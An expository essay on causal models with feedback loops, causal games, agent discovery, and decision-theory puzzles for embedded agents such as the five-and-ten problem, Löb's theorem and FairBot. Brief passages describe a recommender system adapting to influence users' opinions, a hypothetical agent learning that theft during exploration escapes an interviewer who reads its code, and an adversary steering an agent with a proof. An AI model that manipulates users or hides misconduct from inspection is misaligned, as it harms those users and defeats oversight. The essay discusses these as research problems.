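Herbert Simon published a method in 1953 for finding the causal order in a set of equations without being told which equation belongs to which variable. One only has to say which variables come from outside the system. The method then repeats two steps:

1. Find a smallest group of equations that contains exactly as many unknowns as equations.
2. Solve the group for those unknowns, treat them as known from then on, and draw arrows into the group from the other variables in its equations.

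In the bathtub, I, K and g come from outside. The balance equation has one unknown, the outflow, so we solve it first. That leaves the pressure as the only unknown in the drain equation, and the pressure equation then gives the level. We therefore solve for outflow, pressure and level in that order, which is the reverse of the order in which they affect one another from moment to moment.

This order explains the table. Gravity appears only in the pressure equation, which comes last and determines the level, so changing gravity can affect only the level. The drain size appears in the equation that determines the pressure, so changing it can affect both the pressure and the level. Blom and colleagues prove that the order shows what a change can affect whenever each group of equations has exactly one solution before and after the change. In the loop between X and Y, by contrast, each equation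 contains both unknowns, so the method puts the equations in one group and finds no order between them.

The same order can mislead anyone who tries to learn causes from data. Dash simulated bathtubs until they reached equilibrium and gave the results to a standard algorithm that infers a graph from statistical independences. The algorithm returned arrows from outflow to pressure and from pressure to level. If a hose adds or removes water to keep the level fixed, both pressure and outflow change, but someone who took the algorithm's arrows for ordinary causal arrows would conclude that controlling the level affects neither.

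### Naming the equation that an intervention replaces

The hose is only one way to control the level. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, describes three others, each of which replaces a different equation. Suppose we want a level of 2 instead of 3:

| Method | Equation replaced | Level | Pressure | Outflow through the drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tub down to height 2, so that it overflows | Balance | 2 | 4 | 8 |
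| Disable the drain and send the inflow straight to the outflow once the water reaches height 2 | Drain | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Seal the tub at height 2 and keep it completely full | Pressure | 2 | 6 | 12 |

(Mooij makes the outflow proportional to the square root of the pressure, which is more realistic. This changes the numbers but not which variables respond.)

The instruction do(D = 2) therefore has no single meaning. A cyclic structural model cannot distinguish the three methods, because it assigns each variable one equation and an intervention on the variable always replaces that equation. Mooij's models use a bipartite graph, with one kind of node for variables and another for equations, and connect each variable to every equation in which it appears. An intervention must therefore be specified by both the variable and the equation it replaces, as in do(balance: D = 2).

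An intervention can set any of the three variables by replacing any of the three equations. Six of these nine combinations leave a system with exactly one solution. The pump is one of the other three, because it sets the outflow by replacing the drain equation. A hose that adds or removes water until the drain carries the desired amount also sets the outflow, but it replaces the balance equation.

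The bipartite graph also supports a version of d-separation, which gives rules for deciding what stays the same between two situations. For example, the joint distribution of pressure and outflow across many bathtubs would be the same on Mars. Overflowing tubs of different heights also have the same relation between pressure and outflow. The rules don't give this result when comparing ordinary tubs with overflowing ones, because cutting the tub down reverses the causal order. The rules also require every group of equations to have exactly one solution. Mooij leaves learning these graphs from data and adding time to future work.

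### Constraints that interventions switch on and off

Some systems end up in a state that depends on where they started, and for these even choosing the right equation isn't enough. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, use a common chemical reaction as an example. A substrate binds to an enzyme to form a complex, which breaks up into a product and the free enzyme. New substrate flows in at a constant rate and the product flows out.

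Let S, E and C be the amounts of substrate, free enzyme and complex. If all the rate constants are 1, the reaction is at rest when C = 1 and S × E = 2. Many pairs of S and E satisfy this. But the reaction neither creates nor destroys enzyme, so E + C keeps its starting value. The system settles at E = 2 and S = 1 if that value is 3, and at E = 4 and S = 0.5 if it is 5.

No structural causal model of the substrate, enzyme, complex and product can represent this. Holding three of the amounts fixed makes the fourth settle at a value that does not depend on how the reaction started, which determines its structural equation. Doing the same for each amount gives all four equations. None of them contains the starting amounts, so they allow every pair of S and E values with S × E = 2.

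A causal constraints model lists, for each equation, the interventions under which it still holds. The equation for total enzyme, for instance, holds unless someone intervenes on E or C. An intervention can also make a new equation hold, which no intervention in a cyclic structural model can do. If someone fixes C at 1, for example, the difference between S and E stays at its starting value, which it does not do without the intervention.

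The same device handles laws that no intervention can break. The ideal gas law ties the pressure of a gas in a fixed volume to its temperature. A structural model needs two copies of the law, one for each variable, and setting both variables deletes both copies, so the model allows physically impossible combinations. A causal constraints model keeps one copy that always holds, so it has no solution when the variables are set to an impossible combination.

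It can also represent systems that never settle. In the classic equations for predators and prey, both populations normally rise and fall forever around a balance point. The structural model has that point as a solution, which wrongly suggests that the populations come to rest there. Adding a quantity that the cycle conserves removes this solution unless the populations start at the balance point.

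Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for the equilibria of any system of differential equations that has a unique solution from each starting point, with or without interventions. In their general proof, they write a separate constraint for every possible set of intervened variables, which is no simpler than listing the answers. Their models also have no graph. Bipartite models are less general, but they have a graph and include all cyclic structural models as special cases. The problem with the enzyme depends partly on the choice of variables, because an ordinary structural model of the other three amounts is enough if nobody intervenes on the complex.

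### Keeping time in the model

If summaries cause these problems, one could work with the differential equations directly. In *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Kalinin (2026) argues for this in physical systems where influence takes time to travel. In such systems, a loop between two quantities at one instant appears only because the summary leaves out time. The full description has no loop because every arrow leads to a later moment.

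Kalinin also explains why laws such as the ideal gas law seem to have no causal direction. If someone heats a gas in a sealed container, the pressure rises until it fits the new temperature, so temperature drives pressure during the change. Once the gas has settled, only a symmetric equation relates the two, and it doesn't show which one drove the other. To recover a direction, we have to say which quantity an intervention fixes and which one we solve for.

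Differential equations also allow interventions that a static model cannot describe, such as a dose that lasts an hour or a fixed rate of growth. Adding a term λ(x − X) to the rate of change of X pulls X towards x, and λ sets the strength of the intervention. In the loop between X and Y, pulling X towards 4 with λ = 1 gives an equilibrium of about 3.1, and λ = 10 gives about 3.9. As λ grows, the result approaches that of do(X = 4).

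The proposal has limits, most of which Kalinin states. It covers only systems in which influence takes time and no equation has to hold instantaneously, and Kalinin does not claim that cyclic models are illegitimate elsewhere. The proof that structural models are a special case assumes continuous variables, which again excludes Newcomb's problem. For systems that oscillate or behave chaotically, the effect of an intervention depends on when it happens, and no general theory of such effects exists yet. Applying the proposal also requires knowing the dynamics, which data collected at equilibrium often don't reveal.

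### Loops in time itself

Unrolling works because influence runs only from earlier dates to later ones. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, does not guarantee this. Its equations allow closed timelike curves, which are paths on which a traveller always moves towards the local future yet returns to the event where the path started. In 1949, Kurt Gödel found a solution that contains such curves.

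*Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation*, an article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, describes a later example with a wormhole, a shortcut through space and time. A pool ball drops into a pocket, travels back in time through the wormhole, and knocks its younger self into the same pocket. Echeverria and colleagues proved that this story is mathematically consistent. Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics prevent such loops. Against this conjecture, the article points out that general relativity keeps passing precise tests and that nobody has found evidence against wormholes, though this falls well short of evidence that any loop exists.

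Putting dates on the ball's positions does not remove this loop, because its later positions affect its earlier ones. The ball doesn't approach an equilibrium either, since the collision happens only once. All the equations have to hold jointly from the start. If they have no solution, the story cannot happen, and if they have several, the equations don't determine which one occurs.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything in such a loop causes itself. If causes of causes are also causes, then the ball's fall into the pocket is one of its own causes. David Lewis accepted this but denied that any event depends on itself directly, so on his view an event can cause itself only through a chain of other events. The loop as a whole has no cause, and there is no answer to why it happened.

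The article argues that a whole loop causes itself directly, even if nothing outside the loop causes any part of it. Pushing the first domino in a row causes the whole row to topple because it causes every domino to fall. In a loop, each event causes every event in the loop, including itself, so by the same standard each event causes the whole loop. If every part of a war helped to cause a surrender, then the war did too. Similarly, if every part of a loop causes the loop, then the loop causes itself.

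Lewis would reject the step from part to whole. Writing "rr" does not cause someone to write "Larry", even though the name would not be there without it. The article answers that writing "rr" doesn't cause the "La" that comes before it, whereas an event in a loop causes all the other events in it.

This reply deals with the example, but the domino principle is still open to doubt. In every ordinary chain, the event that causes all the links is outside the chain. Ordinary cases therefore fit equally well with a stricter principle, that a chain has a cause only if something outside it causes all its links, under which the loop has no cause. Causal models can't be used to decide between the two principles. An intervention on X replaces the equation that determines X, so it can test whether X affects the other events in the loop, but not whether X affects itself.

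## Decision rules as variables in a causal model

When two people choose at the same moment, each wants to act on a forecast of what the other will do. Their plans therefore depend on each other, even though neither act causes the other, and putting dates on the variables does not remove this loop. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) puts the loop in a separate layer of the causal model, where it connects the agents' decision rules, which are the mappings from what each agent observes to what it does. The acts and their consequences stay in a graph without loops.

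### Building the graph

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses a small game as an example. Rose picks a row and Colin picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Rose's payoff and the second is Colin's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The graph takes three steps:

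1. Draw the ordinary variables: Rose's act, Colin's act and the two payoffs. Each act has an arrow to each payoff. There is no arrow between the acts.
2. Give every variable a parent in an upper layer that holds the mechanism behind it. The mechanism behind a payoff is the payoff function in the table. The mechanism behind an act is the player's decision rule.
3. Draw an arrow into each rule from every other mechanism that matters to the player choosing it. Rose's rule gets arrows from her own payoff function and from Colin's rule. Colin's payoff function would help her to predict his rule, but once she has his rule it tells her nothing more, so it gets no arrow. Colin's rule gets arrows from his payoff function and from Rose's rule.

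The result is a mechanised causal graph. Its upper layer has a loop from Rose's rule to Colin's and back, but its lower layer has no loops, and all arrows between the layers point down. So once the mechanisms have values, the lower layer is an ordinary causal model. Hammond and colleagues call the model a causal game if this is true whatever rules the players adopt and if the arrows in the lower layer are causal.

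Causal theory usually assumes that mechanisms are independent, so changing one doesn't change the others. For example, the physical law that makes air colder at altitude is the same in a country with more mountains. Decision rules break this assumption, because people who learn that the payoffs have changed may behave differently.

### Equilibria as solutions

The upper layer also needs something like an equation for each decision rule. Hammond and colleagues use a rationality relation, which lists the rules an agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. The usual choice is best response, which lets an agent adopt a rule if no other rule would give it a higher expected payoff while everyone else's rules stay the same. The rationality relation is not a function because an agent may be indifferent between several rules.

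A solution of the upper layer is a combination of rules in which each rule is acceptable given the others. If each player makes one decision and plays a best response, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria, the combinations in which nobody gains by changing only their own rule. In the game above, Rose does better with top than with bottom whatever Colin does. Colin's best response to top is left, so the only solution is top and left, where Rose gets 2.

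Other payoffs can leave the graph as it is but change the number of solutions. In matching pennies, each player shows heads (1) or tails (0). Rose wins if the coins match and Colin wins if they differ. Without randomising, the best responses are:

- Rose's rule = Colin's rule
- Colin's rule = 1 − Rose's rule

This is the loop X = Y and Y = 1 − X again, and it has no solution. Now let each rule be a probability of showing heads, p for Rose and q for Colin. Rose's best response is p = 1 if q is above 1/2, p = 0 if q is below 1/2, and any p if q is 1/2. Colin's best response is q = 0 if p is above 1/2, q = 1 if p is below 1/2, and any q if p is 1/2. The only solution is p = q = 1/2.

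This solution exists only because an indifferent player may choose any probability. If both players broke ties in favour of heads, Rose would respond to q = 1/2 by choosing p = 1, and there would again be no solution.

A coordination game has too many solutions. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. In the three solutions, both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a fair coin to choose a side.

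John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise over complete plans. Hammond and colleagues point out that this guarantee can fail if an agent randomises separately at each decision and forgets what it did or knew earlier. It still holds if all agents remember their past acts and observations.

When there are several equilibria, a causal question has one answer for each. We can ask whether a reform would raise someone's payoff in every equilibrium or in at least one, much as Halpern distinguished "would" from "might" for looped equations. We can also assign probabilities to the equilibria. A planner with enough power can avoid having multiple equilibria by changing the game. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) studies how to do this with the best balance of cost and benefit. The new game must have exactly one equilibrium, and nobody may randomise in it, so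 the planner knows what the players will do.

### Settings and responses

Economists had met the same difficulty earlier. White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, extend Pearl's models to cover optimisation, equilibrium and learning. They give each variable two roles. Its setting is the value it has as a cause of other variables, and its response is the value its own equation gives. For matching pennies, this gives:

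- Rose's response = Colin's setting
- Colin's response = 1 − Rose's setting

These equations contain no loop, because the settings are inputs and the responses are outputs. Each pair of settings produces exactly one pair of responses. A pair of settings is an equilibrium if the responses it produces are the same as the settings, and none of the four pairs in matching pennies meets this condition.

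The split also keeps the equation that an ordinary intervention would delete, so the model still covers what the player would have done without the intervention. If someone sets both coins to heads, Rose's response is heads and Colin's is tails, so Colin would rather have shown tails. The dated version of the loop uses each response as the next setting, and it never settles.

Hammond and colleagues compare settable systems with causal games. A settable system includes the algorithm agents use to choose and, where there are several equilibria, the procedure that selects one, so it suits studying a particular learning process. A causal game omits the selection procedure and keeps all the equilibria, which is more useful when we know only that the players are rational.

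### Interventions before and after the choice of rules

Suppose someone makes Rose play bottom in the first game. Her payoff depends on whether Colin knows about it when he chooses his rule.

- If he knows, the intervention is do(Rose's rule = bottom) in the upper layer. It removes the arrows into her rule but keeps the arrow from her rule to Colin's. Colin's best response is now right, and Rose gets 3.
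- If he has already fixed his rule, the intervention is do(Rose's act = bottom) in the lower layer. Colin still plays left, and Rose gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their own payoffs give 1.)

Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. The two differ in what the agents know when they choose their rules, not in the order in which the agents act.

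Rose can therefore raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by committing publicly to bottom, even though top is better for her whatever Colin does. If she instead commits to a fair coin toss between the rows, Colin still prefers right, and she gets 3.5 on average. The best commitment is to play top two-thirds of the time. This makes Colin indifferent, and if he plays right, Rose averages about 3.67.

When only some of the agents know about a change, Mishra and colleagues solve the game in stages. They solve it as the least informed agents see it, hold those agents' rules fixed, make the next change, and solve again for the others.

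One example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each serve one year if both stay loyal and two years if both betray. If only one betrays, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. In equilibrium both betray, for a total of four years. Now suppose the rule changes so that both go free if both stay loyal, but only one prisoner knows this. The uninformed prisoner still betrays. The informed one sees two equilibria, mutual loyalty and mutual betrayal. If she picks between loyalty and betrayal with equal probability, the expected total rises to 4.5 years, so the more lenient rule increases the expected time in prison.

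Hammond and colleagues use a hiring game, which Michael Spence introduced in 1973, to show how these interventions differ from each other and from observation. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. University lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and a job raises either's payoff by 5. The firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

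There are three kinds of equilibrium: nobody goes to university, everybody goes, or half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go. The worker's expected payoff in four situations is:

| Situation | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| We observe that the worker went to university | 3.5 or 4 |
| Someone sends the worker to university after the firm has fixed its rule | Between −1.5 and 3.5 |
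| The firm knows that every worker has to go | 3.5 |
| The firm knows that a fair lottery decides who goes | 4.25 |

The second row covers a wide range because in one equilibrium nobody goes to university. The firm never meets a graduate there, so any way of treating graduates is a best response. If someone then sends a worker to university, the result depends on how the firm's rule treats graduates, which the equilibrium leaves undetermined. Hammond and colleagues list only the two ends of the range. When the firm knows that everyone has to go, it must choose a best response to graduates, and it hires them. Under the lottery, education is unrelated to temperament, so the firm hires everyone.

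Counterfactuals about rules also require us to decide how much we can infer about the imagined equilibrium from the actual one. Suppose both drivers keep left, and we ask what they would have done if a collision had been worse for them. Hammond and colleagues normally recompute every rule after such a change, so the possible answers include both drivers keeping right. They also describe an alternative that keeps as many of the actual rules as possible, which is closer to how people usually reason.

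### Using the graph to find agents

So far we have assumed that we know which variables are decisions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify them by experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it perfectly, but the rock is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

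The main example is a mouse on ice between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse chooses left or right and reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75. Otherwise, it ends up on the other square. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse has learned this, it chooses left.

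The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The algorithm tests them and their mechanisms as follows:

1. For each pair of variables, hold everything else fixed, change one, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. This works even when there are loops, because only direct influence can get through.
2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V. Make everything that W directly affects ignore W, and check that V's mechanism still responds to W's. This shows that W matters for its own sake.
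3. Make everything that V directly affects ignore V, and check that the response disappears. This shows that V's mechanism was responding because of what V brings about.

If an arrow passes both further tests, V is a decision and W is one of the goals it serves. Decisions and goals connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

The mouse's rule responds both to how slippery the ice is and to where the cheese usually is. But if getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position is only a means. The arrow from the cheese's usual location passes both tests, so the algorithm identifies getting the cheese as the goal.

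The mouse must be able to learn about the changes, so the experimenter has to make them in every trial and wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle. Moving the cheese in a single later trial is a post-policy intervention. The mouse still goes right, and if the cheese is now on the left with probability 0.9, the mouse's chance of getting it falls to 0.3.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which acts earn reward. The training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally does not, because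 the policy no longer adapts.

This verdict depends on what counts as part of the rule. A person who hears that the heater now cools the room will use it differently, and Kenton and colleagues treat this as a change of rule. We could equally say that she has one fixed rule that takes everything she hears as input. They accept that their results depend on the modeller's choices in a similar way, since leaving out a variable can change which of the remaining variables the algorithm labels as decisions or goals.

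The upper layer can also expose influence that the ordinary graph misses. Researchers had proposed that a system recommending online content should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. In the ordinary graph, the system seems to have no reason to change those opinions. But engineers often fit such a model to records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. How content changes people's opinions then affects the model, which affects the system's rule. The system therefore adapts to the ways it can influence people.

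Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct graph under five demanding assumptions. For example, every agent must play a best response in every situation after every intervention, and experimenters must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic function.

They also show how the algorithm fails when one of these assumptions does not hold. It merges a human and a robot with the same goal into one agent. It also misses an agent whose act affects only another player's payoff, even if that player's act affects the agent's own payoff. The agent's rule affects its payoff because the other player responds to it, but an agent playing a best response treats the other player's rule as fixed, so it has no reason to prefer one act to another. Its behaviour therefore never responds to the experiments, and the algorithm labels its act a chance event.

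### What best response leaves open

The game between Rose and Colin raises the same issue in a more familiar form. Let top mean taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and bottom mean taking only the opaque box, and let left mean that the opaque box is empty and right that it is full. Rose's payoffs then rank the four outcomes as Newcomb's problem does, and Colin does best by matching his prediction to her rule. If both play best responses, Rose takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty, but if she can commit to taking one box and Colin knows it, the opaque box is full.

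The graph has an arrow from Rose's rule to Colin's in both cases, but under best response she chooses as if it weren't there. Whether she should is part of the dispute between decision theories, and the graph doesn't determine the answer, because the modeller chooses the rationality condition. Hammond and colleagues allow conditions other than best response, such as settling for a rule that is good enough.

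The model also doesn't explain how the players reach an equilibrium. *A semantical approach to equilibria and rationality* (2009) gives the usual explanation, in which each player knows everyone's preferences, works out how everyone would respond to everyone else, and computes the fixed point. It notes that this cannot happen in biological systems whose members do not reason about one another. Even players who do reason this way may not reach an equilibrium. In the coordination game, both drivers can find all three solutions and still collide.

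Another gap is that the best-response relation specifies which answer Rose's comparison of rules must reach, but does not specify how she could carry it out. To show that top is her best rule, we set her rule to top and then to bottom and calculate her payoff each time. We can do this because we are outside the game. If Rose is an embedded agent, the process that compares the rules also determines her rule, and she cannot replace that process to see what would happen. She has to work out what would follow if it selected bottom, although it will select top. If she knows enough about herself to predict this, she is asking about a case that she can already rule out.

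## Agents that can work out their own choice

Once an agent can rule out one of its options, the usual ways of evaluating that option stop working. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, it can't use the usual methods to work out what it would get by taking the $5.

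An evidential reasoner calculates the probability of each payoff given the act:

P(gets $5 | takes $5) = P(gets $5 and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

This has no value. An agent that relies on logic looks instead for true statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x". In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Since the agent does not take the $5, "if I take the $5, I get $5" is true, but so is "if I take the $5, I get $1,000,000".

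The intervention do(act = $5) would give the right answer only to someone whose causal model already includes the act as a variable. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate description of a machine contains a collection of transistors and no single part that is the act. An embedded agent would have to work out for itself where in that description to intervene.

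People rarely have this problem. The philosopher Kocurek argues that conditionals with impossible "if" parts cause trouble only under a strong assumption, which seldom holds for humans but may hold for artificial agents. A person who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. As Demski and Garrabrant note, this odd prediction does no harm, because she still takes the $10. The danger is that an agent takes the $5 and cannot correct itself because its predictions about taking the $10 are absurd. A theorem of logic shows how this can happen to an agent that reasons without mistakes.

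### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since one can encode proofs as numbers, PA can express statements about its own proofs. Let □P be the statement that PA has a proof of P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that P is true whenever PA proves P, then PA can prove P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA accepts □P → P for every P, including false ones, yet PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P.

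A short derivation uses Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □P → P.

1. Add "P is false" to PA as a new axiom. Together with □P → P, it implies that PA has no proof of P.
2. PA has no proof of P exactly when PA stays consistent after someone adds "P is false". The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency.
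3. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
4. So "P is false" contradicts PA, which means that PA proves P.

Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that Gödel's theorem is also a special case of Löb's. If P is a contradiction, □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and PA can prove this only if it can prove the contradiction.

### The five-and-ten problem, line by line

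Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The world pays out whatever bill the agent takes. The agent does the following:

- Search for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
- If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
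- Otherwise, take the $10.

This looks sensible, and one would expect the search to find nothing in favour of the $5. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The following argument uses only facts about the two programs, so PA can carry it out:

1. Suppose PA has a proof of P.
2. The search finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
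3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. P is therefore true. This establishes □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, but P is true only because the agent acts on the proof. Thinking for longer does not help, since an agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, while one that stops searching before it finds the proof takes the $10.

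Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because finding a proof can only lead to the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both acts yield, starting with the shortest, and take the act with the higher proven payoff. In this world it takes the $10, because the true payoffs follow immediately from the world's code. But we could replace the world with a program that behaves identically and is much harder to analyze. A proof of the true payoffs would then be long, while the spurious proof would hardly grow because it doesn't need to analyze the complicated part, so the agent would find the spurious proof first.

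### FairBot

The same theorem can also produce a good outcome. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma are programs that can read each other's code before they choose to cooperate or defect. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can exploit CliqueBot, but it defects even against a program that differs only in formatting. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is more flexible, but two programs that both do this simulate each other forever.

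Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. What happens when two FairBots meet, each needing a proof about the other? Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". The proof, which Vladimir Slepnev found first, goes as follows:

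1. From the programs' code, □A → B and □B → A.
2. So if PA proves both A and B, both are true.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B.
4. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

If no proof were required, each program would copy the other. This is the loop X = Y and Y = X, which has two solutions, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Requiring a proof leaves only mutual cooperation, because a proof triggers cooperation and defection is the default. If two programs instead defected only when they could prove that the other would defect, the same argument shows that both would defect. The proof in the five-and-ten problem likewise triggers taking the $5.

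FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can defect against a cooperating FairBot as long as PA proves nothing false about the programs. Two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect at no risk. Barasz and colleagues therefore construct PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The stronger system is needed when the opponent is FairBot, because FairBot defects only when PA has no proof that the other program cooperates, and PA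 cannot prove that it lacks such a proof without assuming its own consistency. With the stronger system, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

A real program has to stop searching eventually. Levine describes a version by Andrew Critch that considers only proofs of up to k symbols, and two copies of it cooperate once k is large enough. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for k, in any particular proof system, as an open problem. Another group has checked arguments of this kind in the proof-checking language Lean. Mutual simulation can also work if each program has some small probability of skipping the simulation and acting immediately, so that the chain of simulations ends.

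### Doubt about one's own choice

A natural reply to the five-and-ten problem is that no real agent is certain what it will do. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, makes this reply precise by separating the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. The part that forms beliefs can never be sure that the other will run exactly as expected, so it gives every option a nonzero probability and can condition on any of them without dividing by zero.

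This makes the conditional expectations well defined, but they can still lead to bad choices. Suppose an agent almost always takes the $5, and takes the $10 only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. Repairs cost $50. Given that it takes the $10, the agent expects to end up with 10 − 50 = −$40, so it prefers the $5. This expectation is accurate, because the agent's preference for the $5 ensures that only damaged agents take the $10. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the division by zero was not the main problem. The agent wants to know what would result from taking the $10, but conditioning on that action also changes its beliefs about what might have caused the action.

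Uncertainty about which problem an agent faces also doesn't block spurious proofs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole Löbian argument on the assumption that it does.

Hoang proves a further limit with an example in which an agent chooses one of ten boxes. A predictor knows the agent's probabilities for its own choice and puts a prize in the first box that the agent is at most 10% likely to choose. Such a box always exists, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all exceed 10%. The agent can work out where the prize is, but it must still give a probability of at least 90% to choosing an empty box. Hoang concludes that choosing the act with the best conditional expectation is a property that every decision procedure sometimes lacks, rather than a procedure that an agent could always follow.

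### The chicken rule

Another repair, the chicken rule, prevents the agent from proving what it will do. If the agent can prove that it will not take an act, it takes that act immediately. With only two options, it would do the opposite of whatever it proved it would do.

In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule blocks the spurious proof. Suppose PA proved "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". PA also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" from the world's code. Together these imply that the agent does not take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, it does not prove the first statement.

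An agent that acted on the rule would throw away a good option to contradict a proof. But if PA is consistent, the agent never has to do this, because the rule ensures that there is no such proof.

The opposite policy shows why some such threat is needed. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, considers an agent that takes an act whenever it finds a proof that it will. Let P be "the agent takes the $5". PA can then prove □P → P from the agent's code, so it proves P by Löb's theorem, and the agent takes the $5. This argument doesn't depend on the payoffs and works equally well for any other act. An adversary could therefore steer the agent by showing it a suitable proof.

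### Random exploration

For an agent that works with probabilities, the corresponding fix is exploration, which means taking each available act at random a small fraction of the time. The agent can then estimate each act's payoff from experience, for example by sometimes taking the $10 and finding that it gets $10.

*Troll Bridge*, a post by Abram Demski, describes small steps that lead from the chicken rule to exploration. An agent can take an act when it proves that it won't, when it gives the act a probability of zero or below some small ε, or at random with probability ε. In each case, the agent acts against its own prediction so that it has a sound basis for evaluating the act.

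Exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

Even then, an act taken at random may have different effects from the same act taken deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's code and wants to hire someone who would not steal. If the agent steals only when it explores, the interviewer may fail to predict the theft or may excuse it as a one-off. The agent therefore learns that stealing benefits it. But if it normally stole, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

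Exploration is a post-policy intervention, in the terms used earlier for causal games. It changes a single act after others have already responded to the agent's rule, but an agent choosing a rule needs to know how others would respond to a different rule. More exploration does not remove this error, because it produces more data about the same kind of intervention.

### Updateless decision theory by proof

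Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates an option by asking what would follow if the agent's decision algorithm selected it, wherever in the world that algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a version that answers this question by searching for proofs:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
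2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the acts and check whether PA proves "if the algorithm selects this act, this outcome follows".
3. Select the first act for which there is such a proof.
4. If there is none for any outcome, select the first act on the list.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. The agent gets 3 if it alone defects, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. There is no proof that either act leads to 3, because the copy always does the same as the agent. PA does prove that if the algorithm cooperates, both players do and the agent gets 2, so the agent cooperates. Nobody has to tell it where in the world its copy is, because any proof about the payoff has to take the copy into account.

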